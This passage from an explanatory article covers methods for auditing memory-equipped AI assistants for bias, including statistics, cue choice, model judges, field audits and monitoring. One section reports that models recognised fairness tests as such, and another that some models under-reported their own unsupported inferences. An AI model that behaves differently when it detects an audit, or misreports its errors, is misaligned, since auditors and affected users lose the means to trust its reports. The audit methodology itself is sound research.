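Auditors need to count refusals separately. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly for each of two groups. If it instead refuses 15 of the 20 questions it got wrong for one group, its accuracy on the questions it answers for that group rises from 80% to 94%. An auditor who dropped the refusals would conclude that the model served that group better.

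An audit should also measure omitted options separately, because a judge who sees only the finished answer may not notice what is missing. The auditor should list the useful options beforehand and count an option as omitted only for users it suits.

Errors about the user are easier to score in an audit than in ordinary use, because the audit team wrote the user histories and knows every fact in them. The team can count claims that the history doesn't support separately from claims that the history contradicts. Describing a user as unemployed after the history records a new job is a worse error than guessing, without evidence, that the user likes gardening.

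### How many answers are enough?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a cue raises the share of stereotyped answers from 1% to 2%. The number of answers needed for each group is roughly:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.01 and $p_2$ is 0.02. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that the test will wrongly flag an unbiased model 5% of the time. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a rise of this size if it exists. The calculation is:

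$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0099+0.0196)}{0.0001} \approx 2{,}300$$

With 2,300 answers in each group, the auditor would expect about 23 stereotyped answers (1%) in one group and 46 (2%) in the other. Rarer problems need far larger samples, and detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500 answers per group. A small audit therefore couldn't have measured the rates that OpenAI found on ordinary chats.

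The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, and repeated answers to the same request are not. Suppose a team runs 230 requests ten times each, and answers to the same request have a correlation of 0.3. The 2,300 answers then carry only as much information as about 620 independent ones:

$$\frac{2{,}300}{1 + (10-1)\times 0.3} \approx 620$$

Using the same requests for both groups recovers some of this loss, because whatever makes a request prone to stereotypes affects both. The safest approach is to average the runs for each request and treat each request as one observation. Adding requests usually helps more than adding runs. The same applies to histories, since a thousand requests with a single pair of histories may reveal only a quirk of that pair.

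### Testing many differences at once

An audit of 66 tasks at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms even if the model had no bias. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is:

$$1 - 0.95^{66} \approx 97\%$$

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 66 tests, the auditor would flag a difference only if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, was below 0.05/66, or about 0.0008. This makes bias harder to detect. Finding the rise from 1% to 2% would now take about 5,200 answers per group instead of 2,300.

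The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences that the auditor flags, which suits a first search for problems. Bonferroni is better when even one false alarm would do serious harm. With either method, the auditor can avoid losing some statistical power by naming one main comparison in advance and correcting only the others.

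A statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter. GPT-4o judged that answers to female names used simpler language than answers to male names in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. This result remained significant after a Bonferroni correction because the sample was so large, but many readers might not notice the difference. GPT-4o's ratings of simplicity also matched people's only loosely (correlation 0.48).

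A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the model is unbiased, because the audit may have been too small to detect a difference. A better test compares the 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, with the smallest difference that matters. The model fails if the whole interval lies beyond that limit, and passes if the whole interval lies within it in both directions. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the team needs more data.

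### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team wants to know whether notes from when a user was unemployed lower the salary that an assistant suggests after the user has found work. The notes should make no difference if the user states the job, the city, the size of the firm and their qualifications. The team decides that an average difference of $600, about 1% of a typical salary in the test, would matter.

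It collects 200 salary questions from public chats and adds any missing qualifications. Then it writes histories of 50 notes each. Ten notes about everyday life are the same in every history, and one of them records that the user started a new job in June. The other 40 differ:

- **Neutral:** the user asks about gardening, recipes and films.
- **Hardship:** the user asks about benefit claims, CVs, very cheap dinners and sleep, as Dana did.
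- **Comfortable (the swapped history):** the user asks about tax on a bonus, a CV for a promotion, expensive restaurants and sleep.

The notes match in length and date, and the team writes five versions of each history so that the result doesn't depend on a single set. A pilot suggests that 200 questions are enough to detect a difference of about $830 with 80% power. The team asks each question ten times in each of the four conditions, which gives 8,000 answers. A program extracts the suggested salaries, and a model judge that can't see the histories' labels scores the rest. People check 200 of the judge's verdicts.

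| Condition | Average suggested salary |
|---|---|
| No memory | $61,200 |
| Neutral | $60,900 |
| Hardship | $59,700 |
| Comfortable | $61,000 |

The main comparison is between the hardship and comfortable histories, and the difference is $1,300. To test it, the team averages the ten runs for each question and subtracts one average from the other, which leaves 200 differences. Their standard deviation is $4,200, so the standard error is:

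$$\frac{4{,}200}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 297$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about $715 to $1,885. All of it is above $600, so the assistant fails.

Compared with neutral notes, the hardship notes lowered the suggested salary by $1,200 and the comfortable notes raised it by only $100, so the hardship notes caused almost all of the difference between the two. Without the neutral condition, the team would have compared the hardship notes with no memory and attributed the whole $1,500 drop to them, although $300 of it came from having any history at all. To check for randomness, the team also split the neutral runs into two halves, and the averages differed by only $40.

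The team named three other measures in advance, so for each it requires a p-value below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Refusals are equally rare with both histories. The assistant leaves out the advice to negotiate in 31% of answers with the hardship notes and 24% with the comfortable ones (p = 0.002). It describes the user as out of work in 6% of answers with the hardship notes and none with the comfortable ones (p < 0.001), even though every history records the new job.

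The team uses the retrieval log to help locate the fault. The memory system supplied at least one hardship note for 170 of the 200 questions. The average difference was about $1,520 for those questions and about $50 for the other 30. The memory system is selecting irrelevant notes, and these are influencing the model's answers. The team reports that this version of the assistant, with this memory system, suggests salaries about 2% lower to users whose stored notes come mostly from a period of unemployment.

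## Why do audits of the same model disagree?

Two teams can audit the same model carefully and still reach opposite verdicts, often because they tell the model about the user in different ways. For example, one team might store the name Tyrone in the model's memory while the other stores a note that the user is Black, and both describe the result as the effect of race.

### Four ways to signal the same group

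Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether such cues are interchangeable. They used questions about health, salaries and the law whose right answers don't depend on race or gender, and signalled the user's group in four ways:

- a name, in a memory note such as "User name is Tyrone"
- dialect, by rewriting the question in African American English ("I done had unexplained weight loss for two days")
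- a past conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group
- an explicit label, in a memory note such as "User is a Black male"

With three lists of names and two collections of conversations, this made 14.8 million prompts. The researchers gave them to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. For each question $i$ and cue $c$, they calculated how far the cue shifted the model's average answer $y$ from its answer without a cue:

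$$d_i^{(c)} = y_i^{(c)} - y_i^{(\text{none})}$$

If two cues were interchangeable, they would shift the same questions by similar amounts, and the correlation between the two sets of shifts would be close to 1. These are the average correlations for race:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same group, different collections of conversations | 0.92 |
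| Same group, name and explicit label | 0.84 |
| Same group, past conversation and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same group, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same group, different kinds of cue (overall) | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |

A Black user and a White user whose race was signalled by the same kind of cue got more similar answers than two Black users whose race was signalled by different kinds of cue. The choice of cue therefore affected the answers more than race did.

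Noise probably distorts some of these figures. Every shift for a question is measured from the same no-cue answer, so random error in that answer raises the correlations. The dialect results are noisier than the results for each list of names, which average over 200 names, because each question had only one dialect version. This extra noise lowers the dialect correlations, so the models may differ less in how they respond to dialect than the correlation of 0.49 implies.

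### When the gap changes direction

For each cue, Tonneau and colleagues also divided the average result for Black users by the average for White users. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, this ratio ranged from 0.959 to 1.024, so Black users were about 4% less likely than White users to get a favourable answer with one cue and about 2% more likely with another. Two auditors who each used a different one of these cues would report opposite biases in the same model.

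The researchers found such reversals for race in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. That count includes cases where one of the two cues shows almost no gap, such as GPT-5.2's salary advice, where the ratios ran from 0.999 to 1.018. Only three of the nine combinations have published ranges that include gaps of more than 1% in both directions.

A verdict based on one cue differed from the majority verdict across cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender, counting "no gap" as a verdict. Verdicts based on names rarely differed from the majority, but three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were lists of names, so names strongly influenced the majority.

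Audits disagree partly because the model barely picks up on some cues about the user's identity. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from explicit labels, 9% to 36% from names (depending on the list), 10% from dialect, and less than 1% from past conversations.

Cues also change the text in other ways. Adding a past conversation lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to between 182 and 288, and dialect made the sentences simpler. OLMo 2 never predicted from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in those of the other two models. It apparently responded to the wording without inferring the user's race.

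### A second comparison of cues

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, January 2026) reports a similar comparison of six cues. Four were a name or an explicit mention, placed either in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or in the user's own message. The other two were past conversations, written by people for one cue and by language models for the other.

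Each of their ten fictional users had one known attribute (a gender, a race or ethnicity, or an age). Seven models, including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini, gave 10.5 million responses. They answered medical, legal, salary, benefits and political questions, checked medical claims, judged disputes from Reddit, and wrote about political issues.

Each cue was tested in 24 comparisons between groups, covering eight tasks and three attributes. The difference was significant in one comparison when the cue was a name in the system prompt, in nine when it was conversations written by people, and in 20 when it was an explicit mention in the user's message. An auditor who used only the name would therefore conclude that these models hardly respond to who the user is, and would disagree with one who used only the explicit mention.

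Here too, the direction of the effect depended on how the prompt conveyed race. Past conversations often led to higher scores for Black users and lower ones for White users, but explicit mentions of race had the opposite effect on the Reddit disputes and the political writing. Older users got salary suggestions up to $5,000 higher, but only when the prompt stated their age.

Weeber and colleagues nevertheless report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, far higher than most of those reported by Tonneau and colleagues. Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated the shifts from the answers given without a cue.

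Suppose a model suggests salaries of $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 for four jobs. One cue raises the first and third by $1,000 and lowers the other two by $1,000, and a second cue does the reverse. The two resulting sets of salaries have a correlation of 0.997, because salaries differ much more between jobs than between cues, but the two sets of shifts have a correlation of −1. Two cues can therefore have opposite effects even when the answers they produce are highly correlated.

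The studies agree on the main points. Explicit labels change answers more than names do, models seldom connect a past conversation with the user's group, and a single cue is not enough to support a claim of bias. Weeber and colleagues recommend testing several cues, wordings and tasks, and warn that explicit mentions, which are rare in real use, may overstate the effect of personalisation. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting separate results for each cue and the range across cues, instead of one pooled figure. They also advise auditors to check beforehand how strongly a model associates each cue with the group, and what else the cue changes.

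### What a name swap can rule out

An audit that changes only the user's name can find little or no bias, as OpenAI's study of ChatGPT did, even if the model treats users differently when they write in dialect or state their race. Equal answers may also mean only that the model didn't associate the name with a group.

Even for names, a finding of no bias should come with an upper limit on the gap the audit could have missed. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) shows how to set one. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications, loan applications and emergency medical cases that differed only in the person's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing.

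To test whether their analysis would have detected a bias, they planted artificial gaps in the medical rankings. The analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the confidence interval for the smaller gap included zero, so the analysis couldn't reliably detect gaps that small.

Extra data ruled out any ranking penalty for Black job applicants larger than 0.052 places. That limit is below the largest penalty an earlier study of charitable aid reported for a minority group, which was 0.067 places. The data did not rule out a penalty of that size in the loan or medical rankings. Being listed first raised a job applicant by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect measured on the same rankings.

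Models can also recognise this kind of test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equal every time, and when asked what the request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect the identical qualifications instead. Either way, such ties don't show an auditor how a model would rank applicants who differ in other ways.

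The strength of a cue also affects comparisons between models. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested how well open models could infer applicants' backgrounds from their résumés. Every model succeeded every time with the most obvious cues, but success rates ranged from 9% to 69% with the faintest. An auditor who used only obvious cues would have found no difference between the models.

### Could all the results be right?

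One reply is that these audits don't contradict each other, because each cue represents a situation that some users are in. An assistant may have only a new user's name but hundreds of past conversations with another user. GPT-5.2 could then favour Black users in one situation and disadvantage them in another. This fits the conclusion of Tonneau and colleagues that models respond to particular signals, not to race or gender as such.

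The reply seems largely right, but it means that no single cue can support a general claim about how a model treats a group. That depends on how common each situation is:

$$\text{overall gap} = \sum_c w_c\, g_c$$

Here $w_c$ is the share of the group's requests that carry cue $c$, and $g_c$ is the gap with that cue. Suppose 80% of requests give the assistant only a name, and these show no salary gap. Another 15% include a revealing conversation, which lowers the suggested salary by $400, and in the remaining 5% the user states their identity, which raises it by $1,200. The overall gap is −$60 + $60 = $0, although 20% of requests get a different answer. None of these studies measured the shares.

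The reply also depends on the cue resembling something real users do. In the first study, GPT-5 nano translated the dialect questions from formal templates and a native speaker checked them, but people who speak the dialect may not write to an assistant that way.

Auditors also have to decide whether the topic of a conversation is part of the cue. In their study of real conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B's salary suggestions for two users differed by about $1,680 on average when the users had discussed different topics, and by about $1,500 when they had discussed the same one. Whether the users belonged to the same demographic group had almost no effect on this gap.

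An audit that matches topics tests whether a model treats people differently when they talk about the same things. An audit that doesn't match topics tests whether groups get different advice overall, including differences that arise because the groups talk about different things. Both tests are reasonable, and a model could pass one and fail the other.

### How far can auditors trust a model judge?

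Audits that use the same cues can still disagree about the scores. Most large audits rely on a model judge, so they need to show that it agrees with people. The simplest measure is the percentage of identical verdicts, but some of those would match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a judge and a person each approve 90% of answers. They would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.17. If each approved half the answers, the same observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

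In MirageBench, the test of how often models invent facts about users, the judge sorted claims into four categories. A person who couldn't see its verdicts put 89.8% of 400 claims in the same category. Corrected for the 25% agreement expected by chance, that is a kappa of 0.863. On the simpler question of whether a claim went beyond the evidence, kappa was 0.900.

These values are high, but they come from one person, and the judge was more often wrong when it called a claim reasonable. The person considered 14 of those 100 claims unsupported, but disagreed about six of the 200 the judge called unsupported. If the same pattern held across the whole benchmark, the average rate of over-inference would be between 45% and 46%, not 41.6%.

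In PRISK, the test of irrelevant details, narrowing and slant, six reviewers agreed with the judge on 89.7% of verdicts about irrelevant details, 84.8% about slanted answers and 84.4% about which options were useful. But for the first two figures, Wang and colleagues showed the reviewers the judge's score and reasoning and asked whether they were sound. People may accept a plausible explanation of a score they would not have given themselves. There were only 34 records of each kind, individual reviewers' agreement ranged from 71% to 97%, and the figures are not corrected for agreement by chance. The 89.7% is therefore weaker evidence than MirageBench's 89.8%.

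A judge can also be good at one task and poor at another. Checking a claim against three known facts is fairly easy, but predicting what a user will like is much harder. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked four model judges whether real users had been satisfied with parts of personalised research reports. The judges did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

### Can models report their own errors?

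Asking a model to check its own answers can give a different result from using an outside judge. MirageBench had 12 models classify the claims they had just made. Qwen3-8B had the lowest self-reported rate of over-inference, 13.0%, but the highest rate according to the judge, 48.7%. Kimi K2.5's self-reported rate was 58.2%, higher than the judge's 43.1%.

Across all the models, the rank correlation between the two rates was −0.60, so models that reported less over-inference tended to do more of it. However, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.90 to +0.06, which includes zero, and the researchers call the result exploratory. It also depends heavily on the two oldest models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published rates is −0.33.

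The likely explanation is that models label their own claims by different standards. A lenient model labels nearly everything reasonable, while a strict one flags even modest guesses. Self-reported rates are therefore a poor way to choose between models, even if the true correlation is zero.

A model's own checks can still help to find its worst answers. For each model, the researchers paired answers that had an above-median rate of over-inference with answers that had a below-median rate, and measured how often the model's own check gave the first a higher rate. The models were right 58% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and eight of the 12 scored at least 75%.

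### Synthetic and real histories

Many of the audits so far used histories that researchers or language models wrote, which lets the auditor change one fact at a time. But invented histories tend to be fuller and more consistent than real ones. Every PRISK profile, for example, had all ten attributes filled in, while a real assistant may have only two or three.

In Weeber and colleagues' tests, model-written and human-written conversations led to strongly correlated answers, but the model-written ones were among the cues that changed answers most compared with giving no cue. An audit that uses model-written conversations could therefore correctly find that a model responds to something but overstate how much.

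*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models and judged them, and GPT-4o then played each of those people in the same experiment. The simulated users ranked the models in broadly the same order as the people did, but they were poor at reproducing individual judgements, even after allowing for people's own inconsistency. Compared with the real participants, the simulated users also raised different topics, resembled each other more, and were more influenced by where a model appeared on the screen.

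Simulated users may therefore be good enough for deciding which of two systems people prefer on average. But they provide only weak evidence of how a system treats someone with unusual tastes or circumstances, because simulation removes much of the variety that such an audit needs.

Conversations written by people are better, but they still differ from ordinary use. Participants in the main public collections were paid, and many had to start from a set topic or prompt. Researchers then added a question about salary or benefits to conversations where neither had come up. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) instead had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini ask test questions in their own accounts. The results differed meaningfully from those of the usual tests, which give the model no user data.

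An auditor can use synthetic histories to find out what causes a difference and real ones to estimate how large it is in practice. Readers can compare the results of two audits only if both reports disclose:

- the model version, its settings and the memory system
- the exact wording of each cue, its place in the input and the result for each cue separately
- how often the model inferred the intended group from each cue, and how the cue changed the length, style and topic of the text
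- who or what wrote the histories, and whether the topics matched between groups
- the planned comparisons, the number of requests and repeated runs, and the smallest gap the audit could detect
- the scoring instructions, the judge model and its agreement with people who hadn't seen its verdicts, corrected for chance
- how many answers were refusals or unusable, for each group

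## How can deployed assistants be audited on real histories and monitored over time?

Outside auditors usually can't see an assistant's model, its hidden instructions or the system that retrieves its memories. But they can ask it questions through an ordinary account, and its users can share what it has stored about them.

The simplest approach is to open accounts for invented users. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) entered three personas through ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, then asked ChatGPT the same eight questions under each. CyberScoop reports that the nonprofit States United Democracy Center compared Google's AI search answers in a private browsing mode with those given to accounts that had visited election-sceptic websites. Language models can also play the users, as in *AI Pandering* (2026), which tested how ChatGPT and Grok adapt to a person's politics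 within a conversation.

In tests like these, the auditor knows what each account contains and can change one detail at a time. But a few planted facts are a poor substitute for years of a person's questions about work, illness and meals, so auditors need real users to find out how such a history affects answers.

### A test in 160 people's own accounts

In the last days before the November 2026 American midterm elections, Princeton University researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants first told the researchers about their politics, which the researchers never passed on to ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts and recorded the replies. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives the preliminary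 results.

The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, such as "Who should I vote for in the Senate race in Texas?" The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge received all four answers together in random order, without labels showing which used memory.

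The repeats show how much the ratings vary by chance. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the ratings with memory on, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the ratings with it off, the memory effect for one question is:

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i,j}|P_i-T_j| \;-\; \frac{|P_1-P_2|+|T_1-T_2|}{2}$$

The first term is the average gap between an answer with memory and one without. The second is the average gap between two answers given in the same setting, which can only be noise. Suppose the ratings are −2 and −1 with memory, and 0 and 0 without. The first term is 1.5 and the second is 0.5, so the effect is 1 point. (This follows the project's diagram. Its written summary uses only the two answers without memory as the baseline.)

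The average effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale (p < 0.001), and it was largest for questions about news. This result alone doesn't show that memory shifts answers in a particular direction, because the measure would also rise if memory made answers more erratic. The second result shows that, with memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (p < 0.05), or a little under 0.1 points.

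An average that small could come from a tiny shift in every answer, or from about one answer in twelve moving by a full point. Some shifts were large. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the answer without memory was rated 0, while the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. The project chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such shifts are.

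The judges found outright recommendations in only two of 576 answers about how to vote. Both were given with memory on, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Most of the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise. Answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage quoted by Tameez (2026) in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*.

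A shift towards the user's party can make an answer more balanced. When a Republican in Ohio asked about the Senate race, the rating went from −1.5 without memory to 0 with it, so the personalised answer was more even-handed on the judges' scale. The judges come from different companies but might still share a bias about what counts as neutral. Such a bias would affect the comparison between settings less than it would affect any claim about which answer was fair.

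The audit also can't show which memories caused the shift. ChatGPT might have inferred a participant's party, or it might have responded to a stored job or hobby that is more common in one party. Turning memory off doesn't remove all personal data either, because the model often still receives the user's full name and approximate location. The audit therefore measures only the effect of memory, which may be smaller than the total effect of the user's personal data.

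Participants could hide any part of an answer before sharing it, a reasonable protection that may have removed some of the most personalised passages. The sample included only people willing to install a researcher's extension, and they asked the researchers' questions rather than their own. Jain and colleagues' two-week study of students had more natural questions but only 38 participants.

### What donated data reveal

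A field audit shows how memory changes answers but not what the memory contains. To study the contents, researchers have asked users to donate copies of their data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Dash and colleagues studied 80 people who had used this right to obtain their ChatGPT histories. All had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use.

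At the time, ChatGPT saved memories with an internal tool called "bio", which left a record in the exported file. The researchers searched for those records and traced each one to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 people.

ChatGPT saved 96% of these memories without a detectable request from the user. The researchers searched for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory", so they may have missed requests that were worded differently or made in another language, and most participants lived in Europe. Even so, missed requests are unlikely to change the overall finding.

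GPT-4o labelled 28% of the memories as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing the kinds the law protects most strictly, such as health or religion. It labelled 52% as describing something psychological, most often a desire. One memory recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions. The psychological labels are more reliable, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on those and only 74% of the time on personal data.

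The paper also reports that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users said. This figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history, so it doesn't measure how many memories are true. Because that history includes ChatGPT's earlier memories, a false memory could count as support for a later one. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%.

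A separate check of whether users' own words supported each memory is more useful for an audit of bias. GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77% of the memories, directly or in other words, and that another 14% followed logically from what they had said. It rated 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. For example, one person asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT recorded that they like Nirvana, which is only a fair guess. Some of the low ratings were wrong because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded.

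Taken at face value, 9% of the memories is about three doubtful notes per person. That share is far lower than in MirageBench, but MirageBench had models write freely about people they had little information about. A single doubtful note can also affect many answers.

Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, analysed a larger and more international collection of 12,112 memories from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. The main finding was the same, in that only 0.6% of the memories showed any sign that the user had asked for them. About 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit.

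Garimella also counted memories about other people, such as children's ages or an ex-partner's behaviour. There were 703 with identifying details, or 5.8% of the total, spread across more than a quarter of the users. Like the landlord's applicants, these people have no account through which they could check what is stored about them.

GPT-5 labelled this collection, and Garimella describes the analysis as a first pass that took a few hours and still needs checking. The counts of rare items are the least certain. Neither study measured the answers, so neither collection can show that memory treats any group unfairly. Dash and colleagues had only two participants over 64, too few to draw conclusions about how ChatGPT remembers older people.

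The memory feature has also changed since these users donated their data. Both studies counted saved notes, which OpenAI now calls the legacy version of memory. A search for individual "bio" records would miss much of what the newer system stores. The proportion of unsupported notes could be higher or lower now. To find out, researchers would need new donations and a way to export the memory summary with the chats it is based on.

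### What a developer can monitor continuously

Outsiders mostly test assistants at a single point in time, and the next update can make their results out of date. They can repeat the same questions for months, but it is hard to tell why the answers change. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study of 16 million model responses about an American election. The models came to associate Donald Trump more with words such as "competent", but the researchers could not say what had caused such changes.

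A developer can separate the possible causes by testing on frozen copies of memory. The developer keeps a set of histories, synthetic or from consenting users, along with the conversations that the notes came from. Every week, the developer runs the same requests on these histories and measures the gap between matched ones, as in the salary audit described earlier. Ma and colleagues similarly froze the memory every 20 turns in a simulation.

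When both the model and the memory system change, the team can test all four combinations. To test the new memory system, it rebuilds the notes from the original conversations. In this invented example, the figures show how much lower the suggested salary is with notes from a period of unemployment than with comfortable ones:

| | Old memory system | New memory system |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | $500 | $1,150 |
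| New model | $550 | $1,300 |

The new model alone adds $50 to the gap, and the new memory system alone adds $650. Together they add $800, so the remaining $100 comes from the interaction between them. A team that tested only the finished product might have spent weeks searching the model for the fault.

The tests also need a fixed date, because otherwise Dana's spring notes would look older each week and the gap might shrink without any change to the product. A second copy with a running clock would show whether the system starts to disregard old notes, as it should.

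Weekly tests create a statistical problem of their own. If the team raises an alarm only when the gap is three standard errors above its usual level, false alarms are rare, but so are true ones for small changes. Suppose an update widens the gap by one standard error. The test would take about 44 weeks, on average, to notice. A running total works better for lasting changes:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

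Here $z_t$ is the amount by which this week's gap exceeds its usual level, in standard errors. In a normal week $z_t$ averages 0, so the total tends to fall back to 0. After the update $z_t$ averages 1, so the total rises by about 0.5 a week and passes an alarm level of 5 after about ten weeks. Either rule would give a false alarm less than once a decade for a single measure, but a team that tracks 20 measures should expect about one false alarm a year.

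Frozen histories can't reveal problems that nobody thought to include, so a developer should also watch what real users do. ChatGPT users can correct the memory summary and sometimes mark a source as relevant or not relevant to an answer. A sudden rise in corrections after an update would be a useful warning.

Comparing correction rates between groups is riskier, because groups may differ in how often they check their memory summaries. Suppose that, per 1,000 users, 200 in one group open their summary and ten correct something, while 50 in another group open it and five correct something. The first group makes twice as many corrections, but only 5% of those who looked corrected something, compared with 10% in the second. These percentages could also mislead if people tend to look only when they suspect a mistake. Asking a random sample of users to check five notes each would avoid this.

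Complaints also miss some of the most important faults, such as omitted suggestions and prejudiced answers that the user likes.

Small groups are harder to monitor with live data because the team can't write extra histories for them, as it can with frozen histories, and uncertainty grows quickly as the sample shrinks. In the earlier salary audit, the smallest detectable gap was about $830 with 200 questions and would be about $1,660 with 50. The team can combine several months of data for a small group, but it will then notice problems later. It should report "too few data to tell" separately from "no gap found".

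OpenAI tested its new memory system on whether ChatGPT carries forward useful context, follows preferences and stays up to date. None of these aims requires comparing groups of users. A separate OpenAI test uses names to compare groups, but it does not use full histories.

### Measuring gaps without collecting sensitive data

To find out whether an assistant gives worse answers to disabled users, a developer has to know which users are disabled. But recording this is risky, because the data could leak, or reach the model and influence its answers. If the developer leaves such attributes out of memory, as Anthropic does by default with health, race and religion, it can't use memory to compare answers across those groups.

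Counterfactual tests with invented users avoid the conflict because the auditor decides who the users are, but they measure only how the assistant responds to the cues the auditor thought of.

Auditors can also ask volunteers directly and keep their answers from the assistant, as the Princeton researchers did with party affiliation. This gives accurate labels, but volunteers may differ from other users. The groups most worried about discrimination may be the least willing to take part.

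A developer could also guess the attribute from names or conversations. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller:

$$\text{measured gap} = (q_1 - q_0)\times \text{true gap}$$

Here $q_1$ is the share of people labelled as members of the group who belong to it, and $q_0$ is the share of people labelled as non-members who actually belong to it. If these are 80% and 10%, a true gap of $1,000 would be measured as $700.

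The formula assumes that the assistant treats correctly and wrongly labelled members of a group alike. This is doubtful here because the assistant may respond to the same cues that the developer used to guess who belongs to the group. The people whose conversations reveal their group most clearly would then be both the easiest to label and the most affected, so the measured gap could be too large. Guesses from conversations are also often inaccurate, as Neplenbroek and colleagues found. Checking for religious bias this way also means building a system that guesses people's religion.

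Separating the data can reduce the risk. An independent body could hold the volunteers' attributes while the developer holds the scores, and only averages for each group would leave the system. The body would have to withhold averages for very small groups, or add random noise to them, because an average over three people could expose one of them. This protects the smallest groups' privacy but makes unfair treatment of them harder to detect, though combining data from several periods helps a little.

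For most attributes, it might be sensible for developers to test frequently on invented users and to study volunteers less often, to check that the invented users resemble real ones. Developers would then hold the sensitive data only for the study and could delete them afterwards.

### What users can check and correct

Users can correct ChatGPT's summary of what it remembers or select "Don't mention this again", but OpenAI says the second option only reduces future references and leaves the original source in place. To remove a saved memory fully, a user has to delete the memory, the chat where the information first came up, and any copy in files or connected apps. If Dana deleted only a note about her low income, the system could still draw on her conversations about benefit claims.

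Users can partly see where a memory came from, because a personalised answer may have a list of sources under it, with links to a past chat, saved memory, file or email. Neither this list nor the summary is complete, so users can explain an odd remark in an answer more easily than they can prove that a stored fact had no influence.

A user can also run a small version of the Princeton test with ChatGPT's temporary chats, which can be set to "Unpersonalized" before starting. Dana could ask her salary question in five new chats of this kind and five new ordinary ones, giving the same job details each time. She would delete each ordinary chat before starting the next, in case the earlier answer influences the later one. If the unpersonalized answers ranged from $60,000 to $62,000 and the ordinary ones from $57,000 to $58,000, she would have good reason to look at her memory summary. One answer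 of each kind would be very weak evidence.

### Which laws help

The rights most useful to auditors belong to individual users. The GDPR's right to a copy of one's data made the study by Dash and colleagues possible. Users can also have errors corrected under the GDPR and California's privacy law, as Loomba and Leong explain. These rights are easier to apply to an assistant's memory than to a trained model, because the saved notes are usually stored where the company can search them.

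In principle, the GDPR's rights also cover people whom a user has merely mentioned, but a rejected tenant, for example, has no way of knowing that a landlord's assistant holds a note about them. The company running the assistant may also have no reliable way to find the note.

Researchers have fewer rights of their own. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to some company data, but only for services the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines. An auditor studying any other assistant depends on volunteers or the developer's cooperation.

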